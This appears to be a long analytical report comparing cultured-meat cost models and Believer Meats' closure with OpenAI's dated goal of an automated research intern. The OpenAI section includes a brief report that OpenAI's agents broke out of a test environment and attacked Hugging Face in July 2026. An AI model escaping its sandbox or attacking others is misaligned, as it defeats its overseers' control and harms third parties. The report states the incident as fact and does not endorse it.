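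The reviewers also pointed out that companies were finding ways to reduce ammonia. They cited a patent for engineered cells that lower it by up to 20% and noted that bird cells tolerate it better than mammalian cells do. Bird cells may well be a real advantage, but the patent is a weak objection to a model that already assumed a 94% cut. The reviewers suggested adding oxygen-carrying proteins too, since blood holds about 45 times as much oxygen as growth medium. Humbird had not considered this. It would help in a tank fed with air, but in the main design ammonia and carbon dioxide limit the cells before oxygen does.

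The Good Food Institute made a stronger point when it said that Humbird had modelled only one way of growing cells, as single cells floating in a stirred tank. Some companies grow them in clumps or on edible beads. Humbird had dismissed beads because existing methods use one to three grams of them for each gram of cells. That is a good reason to reject plastic beads, but it is weaker for edible beads because they become part of the food.

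The reviewers also questioned the $25 target. They estimated that the world eats about six million tonnes of premium meat and fish a year, so 100,000 tonnes of cultured meat would be less than 2% of that market. A company selling sushi-grade tuna doesn't need to match the price of mince. This is a fair criticism of the target, but it doesn't change the cost estimate.

If the critics are right that amino acids sell at the lowest of the new prices, growth factors cost $1 per kilogram of meat, tanks are a third cheaper, and the plant needs no special buildings, the main design produces cells for about $14 per kilogram. Most of the saving comes from cheaper amino acids. That figure still depends on growing 110 grams of improved cells per litre in a 20,000-litre tank.

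### The density record that was not broken

*The Case for Cultured Meat Has Changed*, an April 2025 article in the trade publication Protein Report, declared Humbird's projections "spectacularly wrong". According to the article, several companies had reached 60 to 90 grams of cells per litre, past his supposed ceiling of 60, and were making cells for $10 to $15 per kilogram. Lever VC, a venture-capital firm, had vetted the figures. The Unjournal warns that the people behind Lever's own report on these companies invest in cultured meat.

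The ceiling of 60 grams per litre applies to tanks fed with air. Humbird's $37 design uses oxygen-rich gas and reaches 110 grams per litre, so the companies' best results are still below what he assumed. If they reached 90 grams per litre with plain air in a large tank, that would improve on his air-fed case, but Protein Report doesn't give the size of the tanks. It also doesn't specify whether the $10 to $15 includes the cost of a plant. The range is close to the $14 above, so it is not absurd, but it could cover only medium, power and wages in a pilot plant that investors have already paid for.

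A higher density comes from Believer Meats, a company that closed in December 2025. The Unjournal's *TEA Comparison*, a largely AI-generated table of cost studies, lists the company's result as 130 million cells per millilitre in perfusion, twice the 65 million in Humbird's perfusion design. The table converts this to about 430 grams per litre, which would be far above the 258 grams at which Humbird expects the liquid to become too thick to stir. The conversion depends on how much each cell weighs. At two billionths of a gram per cell, the density is 260 grams per litre, just above his limit. Humbird did not rule out such densities in a small vessel, and he cites a laboratory that had grown more than 130 million hamster cells per millilitre in a four-litre culture.

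### Eight estimates for 2036

On 8 May 2026 The Unjournal held an online workshop where 24 engineers, company staff, academics and animal-welfare researchers discussed these disagreements. Eight participants' cost estimates for 2036 are now public in The Unjournal's *Beliefs Elicitation Responses* (2026). They estimate the average cost of producing a kilogram of chicken cells, which The Unjournal's *Cultivated Meat Workshop* defines as pure cells, weighed wet. Five of the eight also estimated the cost of the medium, and subtracting this from their totals gives the amount they allowed for all other costs.

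| Participant | Cost per kg in 2036 | 80% range | Medium and growth factors | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "FN" (pseudonym) | $1 | none given | none given | |
| Andrew Stout, Tufts University | $8 | $4–12 | $4 | $4 |
| Another Tufts participant | $10 | $2–100 | none given | |
| "PersonABC", industry | $20 | $15–30 | $6 | $14 |
| Elliot Swartz, GFI | $25 | $18–40 | $9 | $16 |
| Zhuoran Du, University of New South Wales | $50 | $30–80 | none given | |
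| Claire Bomkamp, GFI | $60 | $30–90 | $28 | $32 |
| Stefano Lattanzi, Bruno Cell | $100 | $80–200 | $14 | $86 |

The median is $22.50, close to the cost of Humbird's soy version. Eight volunteers are too few to give that number much weight, but their ranges are more informative. Stout, Swartz and Lattanzi are each 80% sure of a range that doesn't overlap with either of the others, so at least two of them are overconfident or unlucky.

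Company staff were not the most optimistic participants, although the public record might have suggested they would be. Lattanzi, who runs an Italian cultured-meat company, gave the highest figure, and the two participants from Tufts gave some of the lowest. Lattanzi has less reason than most founders to talk up the market, since Italy banned the production of cultured meat in 2023. People may also answer a researcher's form more frankly than they speak to investors.

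The $1 estimate is hard to defend because it is well below the $3.87 floor and "FN" gave no reason for it. The Tufts participant who estimated $10 admitted relying largely on "vibes".

Stout's calculation of $8 per kilogram seems to contain an error. Stout assumes that medium costs $0.50 per litre, that each litre holds 75 grams of cells, and that 10% of the cells are lost at harvest. Stout also assumes that the operator draws off half the tank every day for a month and refills it with medium. Stout gets $3.80 per kilogram for the medium and doubles it to cover equipment and processing. But the formula counts a full tank of cells as harvested each day instead of half. If each litre yields 67.5 grams after losses, a kilogram takes about 15 litres of medium, which cost $7.40. Doubling that gives roughly $15, above the top of Stout's range.

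Swartz and Lattanzi nearly agree on the cost of the basic medium, at $8 and $9 per kilogram of meat, but their totals differ by a factor of four. Swartz, a GFI scientist who co-wrote the amino acid analysis, wrote that medium would be cheap and that the open questions were productivity and capital. Swartz rejects Humbird's amino acid prices but expects everything except medium and growth factors to cost $16, slightly more than the $14.57 in Humbird's main design.

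### How much meat comes out of a tank

Some participants also estimated how many kilograms of cells a cubic metre of tank would produce per day. Stout's central figure was 37.5, Lattanzi's was 3 and Swartz's was 2.25. Humbird's design implies about 39, since his plant makes 6,800 tonnes a year in 480 cubic metres of production tanks. That is 17 times what Swartz expects in 2036.

Swartz and Lattanzi may have understood the unit differently, but output at the largest working plant suggests they didn't. If Vow's 35,000 litres of tanks in Sydney do produce the reported tonne a week, that is about 4 kilograms per cubic metre per day. The Humbird study, which made investors doubt cultured meat, assumed tanks nearly ten times as productive, though Vow's plant may not be running at full capacity and its product may need gentler treatment than mince.

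Humbird's column for ordinary cells shows how expensive low output is. In that column, the tanks yield about 2.3 kilograms per cubic metre per day, almost exactly Swartz's forecast, and the meat costs $237 per kilogram. Swartz's $25 would be right at that output only if everything other than medium and growth factors cost about a thirteenth of what Humbird assumed per litre of tank. Cheaper steel and simpler buildings might halve that cost. It is hard to see where the rest of the reduction would come from unless the tanks also produced much more.

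Much of the study therefore still holds. Nobody has publicly shown animal cells growing at 110 grams per litre in a 20,000-litre tank, batch after batch, let alone in 24 such tanks side by side. Nor has anyone shown that a plant of that size can operate without clean rooms. Humbird estimated that eliminating them would save at most $3 per kilogram, and a few extra lost batches could easily cost more than that. According to The Unjournal's workshop notes, even his figures may be optimistic compared with what producers see at the contract plants they rent today. A company could settle more of this argument by publishing a year's output per cubic metre, with lost batches included, than by announcing another price per litre of medium.

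## Believer Meats: a published cost model and a closed factory

Believer Meats, an Israeli company, tried to beat the numbers in Humbird's spreadsheet while engineers argued over them. It published two peer-reviewed papers on growing chicken cells at very high density, then built a large plant in North Carolina and received US clearance to sell its chicken. It closed in December 2025 without delivering a product to any consumer.

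Believer Meats grew out of a research project led by Yaakov Nahmias, a biomedical engineer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and began operating in 2018 as Future Meat Technologies. According to Fast Company's *Inside the stunning collapse of Believer Meats, the $600 million lab-grown meat*, it rose by promising to be the first to make cultured meat a low-cost commodity. CTech's *Once valued at $600 million, what went wrong at collapsing Believer Meats* reports that it raised $347 million in 2021, on top of an earlier $43 million. In 2022 it changed its name to Believer Meats and hired Gustavo Burger, a former Kraft Heinz executive, to turn the science into a product.

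### A price from two-litre tanks

Pasitka, Nahmias and colleagues published their first paper in Nature Food in late December 2022. They had grown fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, from fertilised chicken eggs until some began to divide without limit, with no gene editing. They then grew these cells floating freely in liquid, at more than 100 billion cells per litre. Nahmias said in FoodNavigator's *Believer Meats study in Nature Food shines light on cultivated meat metrics* (2023) that this density cut projected costs threefold, to about $7.50 per pound of cells, or $3.30 per pound of a hybrid of cells and plant ingredients. If the plant ingredients cost $3 per kilogram, the hybrid was about one third cells.

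If a threefold cut brought the cost down to $7.50 per pound, the starting figure was $22.50, which is close to Humbird's estimate of $51 per kilogram (about $23 per pound) for a perfusion plant. So Nahmias seems to have divided a sceptic's estimate by three instead of adding up the costs of a plant. But by Nahmias's own comparison, the new density was only 84% higher than Humbird had assumed. Even if that divided every cost by 1.84, $51 per kilogram would fall only to about $28, or $12.60 per pound.

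Nahmias also argued that the factory could be smaller. In Humbird's analysis, cells double about three times in each tank before moving to one ten times as large. Believer's cells doubled five times, so Nahmias said a factory would need only two thirds as many bioreactors. He may be right about the number of tanks, but the savings would come from the small ones. Five doublings multiply the cells 32 times, so one 625-litre tank could feed a 20,000-litre tank, replacing two feeder tanks of 200 and 2,000 litres. That would reduce total tank volume by only 7%.

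Elliot Swartz of GFI called the paper the most comprehensive study of cultured-meat production yet published. Swartz also noted that the team had used two-litre tanks with a high flow of fresh medium, and told FoodNavigator that nobody could assume the same cell densities in vessels 10,000 times larger. Nahmias agreed that the flow was too high for commercial use and promised further papers on a process that would scale.

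### Keeping the cells and draining the waste

*Continuous Manufacturing of Cultivated Meat* (Pasitka and colleagues, 2024), also in Nature Food, describes the process, which is a form of perfusion. A pump draws liquid from the tank and sends it along a membrane with very fine pores. Used medium and waste pass through the pores, while the cells return to the tank. Fresh medium replaces what has drained away. Every day the operators also remove some of the cells, and the rest multiply to replace them.

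According to Hebrew University's *Breakthrough in Cost-Effective Production of Cultivated Meat*, the culture ran for 20 days and reached 130 billion cells per litre, which the university put at about 430 grams. The medium contained no animal ingredients and cost $0.63 per litre. Nahmias had given a figure of just under $5 for the first paper.

If operators harvest a quarter of a tank's cells each day, a litre that holds 430 grams yields 2.15 kilograms in 20 days, five times as much as a single full batch. But the filters add ways for a run to fail, which is why most participants in The Unjournal's 2026 workshop expected the first commercial plants to grow cells in batches.

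AgFunderNews' *What went wrong at Believer Meats?* reports that the 2024 paper draws on small perfusion reactors and some "hands-on experience" at 300 litres. The factory in the paper is a model, and The Unjournal lists three versions of it, each with 50,000 litres of tanks.

| Modelled plant | Tanks | Cost per kg | Cost per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large perfusion tanks | 2 of 25,000 litres | $13.75 | $6.24 |
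| Filter as in the 2024 experiments | 10 of 5,000 litres | $15.03 | $6.82 |
| Older type of filter | 25 of 2,000 litres | $22.27 | $10.10 |

The cheapest version is the furthest from any experiment, since its tanks are more than 80 times the size of the 300-litre tank. All three versions assume continuous production. The yearly capital charge is 14.6% of the investment, which would recover the investment over ten years with a 7.5% annual return. That rate of return suits a mature industry better than a first plant.

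### What was in the $6 pound

Most people heard only one number from the model, the cost per pound. Science Museum Group's *A cost effective way to grow meat in the lab* gives it as $6.20, about the price of organic chicken. The Unjournal attributes the $6 figure to a half-plant product, citing a GFI report, and lists pure cells at $13.75 per kilogram, citing the paper's supplement. But $6.20 per pound is $13.67 per kilogram, nearly the same as the pure-cell figure, so the two numbers can't describe different products unless plant protein costs as much as chicken cells.

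One of the labels is probably wrong, and the price of the medium suggests it is the one for pure cells. Gibbons and colleagues estimated that a kilogram of cultured meat takes at least 28 litres of medium. At $0.63 per litre, 28 litres cost $17.64, which is more than the supposed total for pure cells. A participant in The Unjournal's workshop described about 20 litres as a near-term target for numerous companies. That would still cost $12.60, leaving $1.15 per kilogram for the tanks, building, staff and power.

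Unless Believer's process needed unusually little medium, $13.75 makes more sense as the price of a half-plant product than of pure cells. If the plant half costs $3 per kilogram, the cells cost about $24 per kilogram, slightly more than the cost of Humbird's main design at the new amino acid prices. Comparing a blend with pure cells may explain much of the gap between the two studies, which the workshop's organisers had presented as strikingly different, at $6 a pound against $17 to $23.

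### The plant in Wilson

Believer committed to a factory before it had published even the two-litre results. In *Governor Cooper Announces Food Tech Company to Build First Large-Scale Production Facility* (7 December 2022), the North Carolina Governor's Office put the initial investment at more than $123 million and said the plant would create up to 100 jobs in the town of Wilson. The company first said the plant would make at least 10,000 tonnes a year, and later 12,000.

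The factory was remarkably cheap for that output. Fast Company put its cost at $125 million, which is about $10,400 per tonne of yearly capacity, compared with about $48,000 for Humbird's main design and about $45,000 for CE Delft's. If Believer was counting tonnes of a product made half from plant ingredients, its cost doubles to $20,800 per tonne of cells, still less than half of either design's. Very dense cultures could explain some of the difference, but only if they worked in the large tanks.

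American regulators then cleared the product. Protein Production Technology reports that the Food and Drug Administration accepted Believer's safety assessment in July 2025 and that the Department of Agriculture approved its label and its plant on 31 October. On 1 December, Burger told the staff on a video call that the company was laying them all off. According to Fast Company, a major backer had withdrawn and a lender had refused a loan.

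### What usually happens to first plants

Engineers already had good evidence about plants of this kind. In 1978 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began asking companies what had gone wrong with their most innovative factories. In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) analysed 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada. They compared each plant's successive cost estimates with its final cost, after adjusting for inflation and for changes in what the owner wanted built.

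Companies had repeatedly underestimated the cost of the advanced plants. Over half of the 44 plants also missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. Merrow and colleagues found that most of the variation in cost error came from how much of the technology was new, how poorly the company had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. Planners could have known all of this early on. Many people in the industry blamed inflation, new regulations, strikes or bad weather, but these were not the main causes.

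Estimators can't price the problems a new process step will cause because nobody has encountered them yet. Vague plans also leave room for optimism, because an estimator who is free to choose an item's specifications can choose cheap ones. Once the specifications are set, a professional has to price the item properly. Merrow and colleagues also described an "Anytown, U.S.A. syndrome", in which a hypothetical site routinely costs less than any real one. The 2024 paper doesn't specify a site for its 50,000-litre plant.

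The technology in Believer's Wilson factory was very new. AgFunderNews understands that the factory had vessels of 50, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 litres, and that staff had not yet validated the process at every stage. Start-up took an average of seven months for the plants in RAND's sample, and 34 months for the slowest. Believer ran out of money about a month after finishing construction, so its plant never reached the period in which half of RAND's plants fell short.

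Chemical plants are an imperfect guide to cell culture, and the companies made the final choice of which plants to submit. But the sample includes only finished plants, and leaving out abandoned projects may make new technology look better in RAND's figures than it is.

### Four explanations for the closure

The technical explanation comes mostly from anonymous sources. One told AgFunderNews that everyone had hoped the technology "was farther along than it was", and mentioned contamination as the obstacle to growing cells consistently at scale. Another said the plant had been due to send out samples in early 2026 and start production that spring, but technical problems had delayed the work. A third claimed that the process "wasn't working at small scale". This could be true even if the published results are accurate, because a few good runs can support a paper without showing that the process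 is reliable enough for a factory to run all year.

Investment in the whole field was also falling. Cultured-meat companies raised $989 million in 2021, $807 million in 2022, $177 million in 2023 and $55 million in 2024, according to AgFunder figures quoted in CTech's *After over $390 million in funding, Believer Meats abruptly shuts down*. Believer's round made up more than a third of the 2021 total. A company that needed another $100 million was seeking nearly twice AgFunder's total for 2024, or most of the $139 million that GFI counts for that year.

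Other companies got into trouble in the same period. RFD-TV's *Investments in cultivated meat were down significantly in 2023* reports that New Age Eats shut down for lack of funds and Finless Foods made large cuts. GFI's count of specialised companies fell from 155 in 2024 to 142 in 2025, partly because of mergers such as Gourmey's with Vital Meat. Watson (2026), in *GOOD Meat's Singapore cultivated meat assets seized, set for auction*, reports that a court officer seized bioreactors of up to 6,000 litres from the Singapore plant of Eat Just's GOOD Meat division. According to the auctioneer, they had never been used.

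The funding collapse and the technical problems are hard to separate. Venture capital became scarce for most industries, and GFI notes that AI companies took nearly half of all global funding in 2025. But GFI also found that investment in cultured meat fell more sharply than in related sectors. Investors presumably noticed that products were late and costs were still high.

Aleph Farms is a useful comparison because it faced the same investors. It also planned to build a large American plant after raising $105 million in 2021, but its chief executive, Didier Toubia, told AgFunderNews that the company paused that spending a year later. Aleph was still operating in 2025 and raised $29 million, the largest cultured-meat deal of the year. Comparing two companies doesn't prove much, but it suggests that the decision to build early contributed a lot to Believer's closure. An AgFunderNews source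 blamed the size of Believer's 2021 funding round, saying that a company that raises so much has to promise a quick return, which required a huge factory.

The construction debt explains when Believer closed better than it explains why. Gray Construction, which built the plant, claimed it was owed $34 million. CTech reports that Believer agreed in October 2025 to pay $22 million by 5 December and the rest in 2026, and that Gray sued after Believer failed to raise the cash. The debt was less than a tenth of what Believer had raised. If the plant cost $125 million and $34 million of that was unpaid, the company had spent about $300 million on other things.

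State bans are the weakest explanation. The Unjournal lists bans in Alabama, Florida and Montana, but Believer's plant was in North Carolina and had nothing to sell. The bans may have made investors more nervous about the American market, though they did not stop Upside from launching a blended chicken product in November 2026. In *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*, Ataman (2026) reports that the product is going to restaurants, corporate campuses and university dining halls.

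### How much to infer from one bankruptcy

The Unjournal's organisers told their workshop that the closure was "one new data point, not a verdict" on the cost model. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a reader thought there was a 30% chance that the model was about right. With funding so scarce and the builder unpaid, Believer might have had a 60% chance of failing even if the model was right, and a 90% chance if it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new probability is

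0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 22%

These inputs are invented, but the probability will not change much as long as the company was likely to fail whether or not its process was sound. The reports of contamination should count for more than the bankruptcy, because they would be less likely if the process were sound. A year of output from the large tanks would have been better evidence, but Believer never reached that stage.

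GFI reports that Vow has produced quail cells at the 20,000-litre scale in Sydney, so Believer's failure doesn't show that animal cells can't be grown for food in tanks of that size. But Vow sells its quail as foie gras and other delicacies, so we can't infer much from its success about whether cells grown at Believer's density can be cheap enough to replace ordinary chicken.

The Wilson factory may still produce meat under another owner. A court-appointed receiver was liquidating the North Carolina subsidiary by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Israeli Cultivated Meat Company Gets US Bankruptcy Recognition* (2026). Harvey reported in June that Upside was the preferred buyer of the plant and that others could bid until 20 July. Upside confirmed its interest and said the site would let it expand production much sooner. Upside would bring its own cells and methods, so even a successful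 restart might not test the process that Pasitka and colleagues described.

A low price from the restarted plant could also reflect a discount on the factory rather than cheaper production. Suppose a buyer paid $25 million for a factory that had cost $125 million to build, and made 1,000 tonnes of cells a year. At a yearly charge of 14.6% of the purchase price, the plant would add $3.65 to the cost of each kilogram, compared with $18.25 at the full price. The cells would be $14.60 per kilogram cheaper because Believer's investors and creditors had absorbed the loss.

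## OpenAI's dated target for an automated research intern

Believer Meats closed before anyone could compare its factory's output with its cost model, but OpenAI's best-known target has already come due. In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 it announced that it had one. It met the target on time, but it also wrote the definition, collected the data and declared the result. How much this success supports confidence in its next target, set for March 2028, therefore depends on what the data measure.

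### What Altman and Pachocki said

Chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki presented the roadmap in a livestream on 28 October 2025. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Altman set goals in a recap on X of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal", but said the public should know about it because its potential impact was so great.

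With that warning attached, the statement was a target. The Information nevertheless described it the next day as a "very specific prediction". After the deadline, Altman also described it as a prediction. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026), a report on OpenAI's developer conference of 29 September, says he told the audience that the company had predicted a year earlier that it would get there within 12 months. This ambiguity suits any company, because it can wait to see whether it meets the date before calling it a forecast or an ambition.

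OpenAI had good reason to impress investors. It had just announced a new corporate structure, and Altman said on the livestream that it had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing infrastructure. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that Altman expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to sustain that spending. Cultured-meat founders were also raising money when they named their launch dates, and nearly all of those dates were too early.

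Altman's other dated forecast was too modest. By 2026, he thought, the company's models would begin to make "small new discoveries", and two years later they might manage "big ones". At the September conference, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said its models had already helped solve more than 100 maths problems that had been open for decades.

### The definition used in September

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the post that announced the result, defines a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". These include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

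The length of "a few days" was already part of OpenAI's goal in March 2026, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the company's plans. Another part of the goal may have become easier. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's report on the livestream, Pachocki wanted the intern to handle whole pieces of work from start to finish and to reliably propose follow-on experiments. Under the September definition, a system that runs an experiment someone else has specified counts as an intern even if it cannot propose the next one.

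The definition also lacks a success rate, so "can carry out" could mean nine times in ten or one time in ten. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its researchers gave them. That is enough if an intern has to succeed 30% of the time, but if it has to succeed half the time, OpenAI announced its result too early. METR's figure, a 50% success rate on 27-hour tasks, is more favourable, but it comes from tasks with checkable answers.

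Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, used a simpler standard. In July 2026 he told The Information that for most tasks he would choose the company's newest model, GPT-5.6, over a human intern. He was only giving his own opinion of his employer's product, but he did at least compare it with real interns.

### What the measures count

OpenAI backed its claim with unusually detailed data on its own research staff and published newer figures on 18 November. The table combines data from the September post with the later figures as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, mostly by writing and running code.

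| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays per human workday | under 1 (before June) | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Median daily use per researcher, at list prices | modest | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | – | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | – | 35% |

An agent workday is eight hours of an agent running, so 3.1 workdays means about 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour day a person works. This is possible because agents can run overnight and several can run at once. The October figure is an average per researcher, and OpenAI may not have calculated it in quite the same way.

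These hours are an input to research, as tank volume is an input to meat production. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless reported in Fortune that the agents produced "more than three days of research output" for every day that people worked. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the figure measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. An agent that spends eight hours pursuing a bad idea adds a full workday to the total.

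Even useful agent work may speed up research less than the hours suggest. OpenAI warns that the tasks agents handle worst will take up more and more of people's time and become the bottleneck. Suppose agents take over a share *p* of the work on a project, do it *s* times as fast as people did, and everything has to happen in sequence. The whole project then speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

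If agents do half of the work ten times as fast, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. If they do that half instantly, the project still goes only twice as fast, because people do the other half at their old pace.

The spending figures show what an outside customer would pay for the same use, not what it costs OpenAI. The heaviest users are far above the median. In August, a researcher at the 90th percentile had usage worth more than $7,000 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 a day for November's report. OpenAI also found that its research staff's median use of Codex, its coding agent, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, measured by the amount of text the agent produced.

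People don't usually keep using a tool that wastes their time, so all this use is some evidence that the agents help. But the researchers don't pay the bill, and their employer wants the agents to succeed. OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued the agents. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best ones, but the trade was hypothetical.

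The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output. In August 2026 the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing capacity also grew a lot over that period, so some of the increase could have happened without agents. Counting experiments also gives equal weight to one that changes the next model and one that teaches nobody anything. In the same post, OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it describes work that people used to do and now rarely need to.

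Success rate by task length is the most informative measure of whether OpenAI has an automated research intern. For the September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those were mostly vague or exploratory, the success rates apply only to the part of research that is easiest to judge.

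Researchers also changed what they delegated. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. A researcher who delegates equal numbers of both would see a 52% success rate. Delegating three checks for every coding task would raise it to about 66% without any improvement in the model. OpenAI acknowledges that better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise in success rates since March. Because the rate doubled for shorter tasks and nearly tripled for longer ones, better models probably explain much of the rise too.

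People were still heavily involved. Over the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. That count doesn't distinguish correcting a file name from rescuing the whole project. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By late September, according to Patwardhan, the models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. That is impressive for software, but an intern with the same record would still need a lot of supervision.

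### Who kept the score

Outsiders can judge this target because OpenAI named a month, said what it meant by an intern and published numbers, some of them unflattering. Few cultured-meat companies did as much. Mosa Meat gave no cost per kilogram when it announced its "cost-parity milestone", and Eat Just promised a nugget "sometime this year".

OpenAI still largely judged its own success, since it chose the definition, the classifier and the announcement date. The tasks and the agents' transcripts are private, so nobody outside can recount the successes or find out what would have counted as a failure. Readers of the CE Delft study had a similar problem with the company figures behind it, but anyone could check the arithmetic, which is how an outsider found the tank with no room for liquid. A comparable check for OpenAI would be a set of research tasks fixed in advance and graded by someone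 else.

No outside test has done quite that, but some come close. Hong (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released two months after it announced its intern. The result counts against reading "intern" as "someone you could hire", but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because an employee has to be better than an intern and Epoch's work differs from training models.

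Evidence from Anthropic, a competitor, makes OpenAI's account more believable. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself. METR then examined Anthropic from outside and found that the company's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, the roughly twofold acceleration measured at Anthropic is a better guide to research speed than OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent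 workdays.

### Choosing the question

Kahn describes the system OpenAI wants by March 2028 as one that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Setting good questions requires what is often called research taste, the judgment of which ideas deserve the time. In August 2026, two groups working with Anthropic published studies relevant to research taste, with very different results.

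*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good research proposals from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote AI safety research proposals, and experienced researchers scored each from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. Models had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would manage 77%.

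The margin of error for each model is about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Almost all the others were statistically hard to tell from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and a version of GPT-5.6, the model Brown preferred to an intern. Yet both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Still, the test may exaggerate the gap. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so the human score of 77% depends on leaving out the proposals that experts argue about. Fable 5 also scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those are among the 92, it got only about four of the remaining 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each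 one answers it and too little to the quality of the research. Training might correct this bias fairly quickly.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a problem that already had a score. They chose ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and asked agents to train each one out of a small open model. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw its score on a shared leaderboard and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

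share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model answers honestly 40% of the time and training raises this to 91%, the method has closed 85% of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

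The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and Chen and colleagues carried out the proposals. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures the researchers covered. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

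The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the people. At the study's rate of about $4 an hour per agent, five agents cost $128 in that time, not counting the chips that trained the models. One researcher working eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, because the people never saw a result and so couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

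They also ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. This counts somewhat against the view that people will supply the judgment while AI does the work. An agent that can test an idea and get a score in half an hour doesn't need much taste, because it can try a hundred bad ideas. Taste matters more when a single trial ties up a large share of a company's chips for weeks, or when no benchmark can show whether the trial worked. People had also made the largest choices before the agents started, by deciding which failures mattered and which benchmarks measured them.

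Who decides what counts as success therefore separates an intern in OpenAI's sense from a researcher more than the length of the task does. Longer tasks alone won't close that gap, although it may already be narrowing. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that human researchers would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

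OpenAI may also choose to slow down. In July 2026, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and still met the September date. Pachocki wrote in September that progress would increasingly depend on how well people can monitor these systems, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Cultured-meat companies that missed their dates had usually run into trouble with money, cells or regulators. If OpenAI misses March 2028, outsiders will need to find out whether the system didn't work or the company held it back.

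## OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI test: an expensive demonstration and later prices

OpenAI let an outside group test its unreleased model o3 ten months before Altman set a date for an automated research intern. The group published the scores on 20 December 2024, with an estimate of the cost per answer. At its highest setting, o3 used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on each puzzle. By July 2026, a similar score cost about two cents per puzzle. Mosa Meat says it took twelve years to cut its costs by roughly as much.

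### Coloured grids and hidden answers

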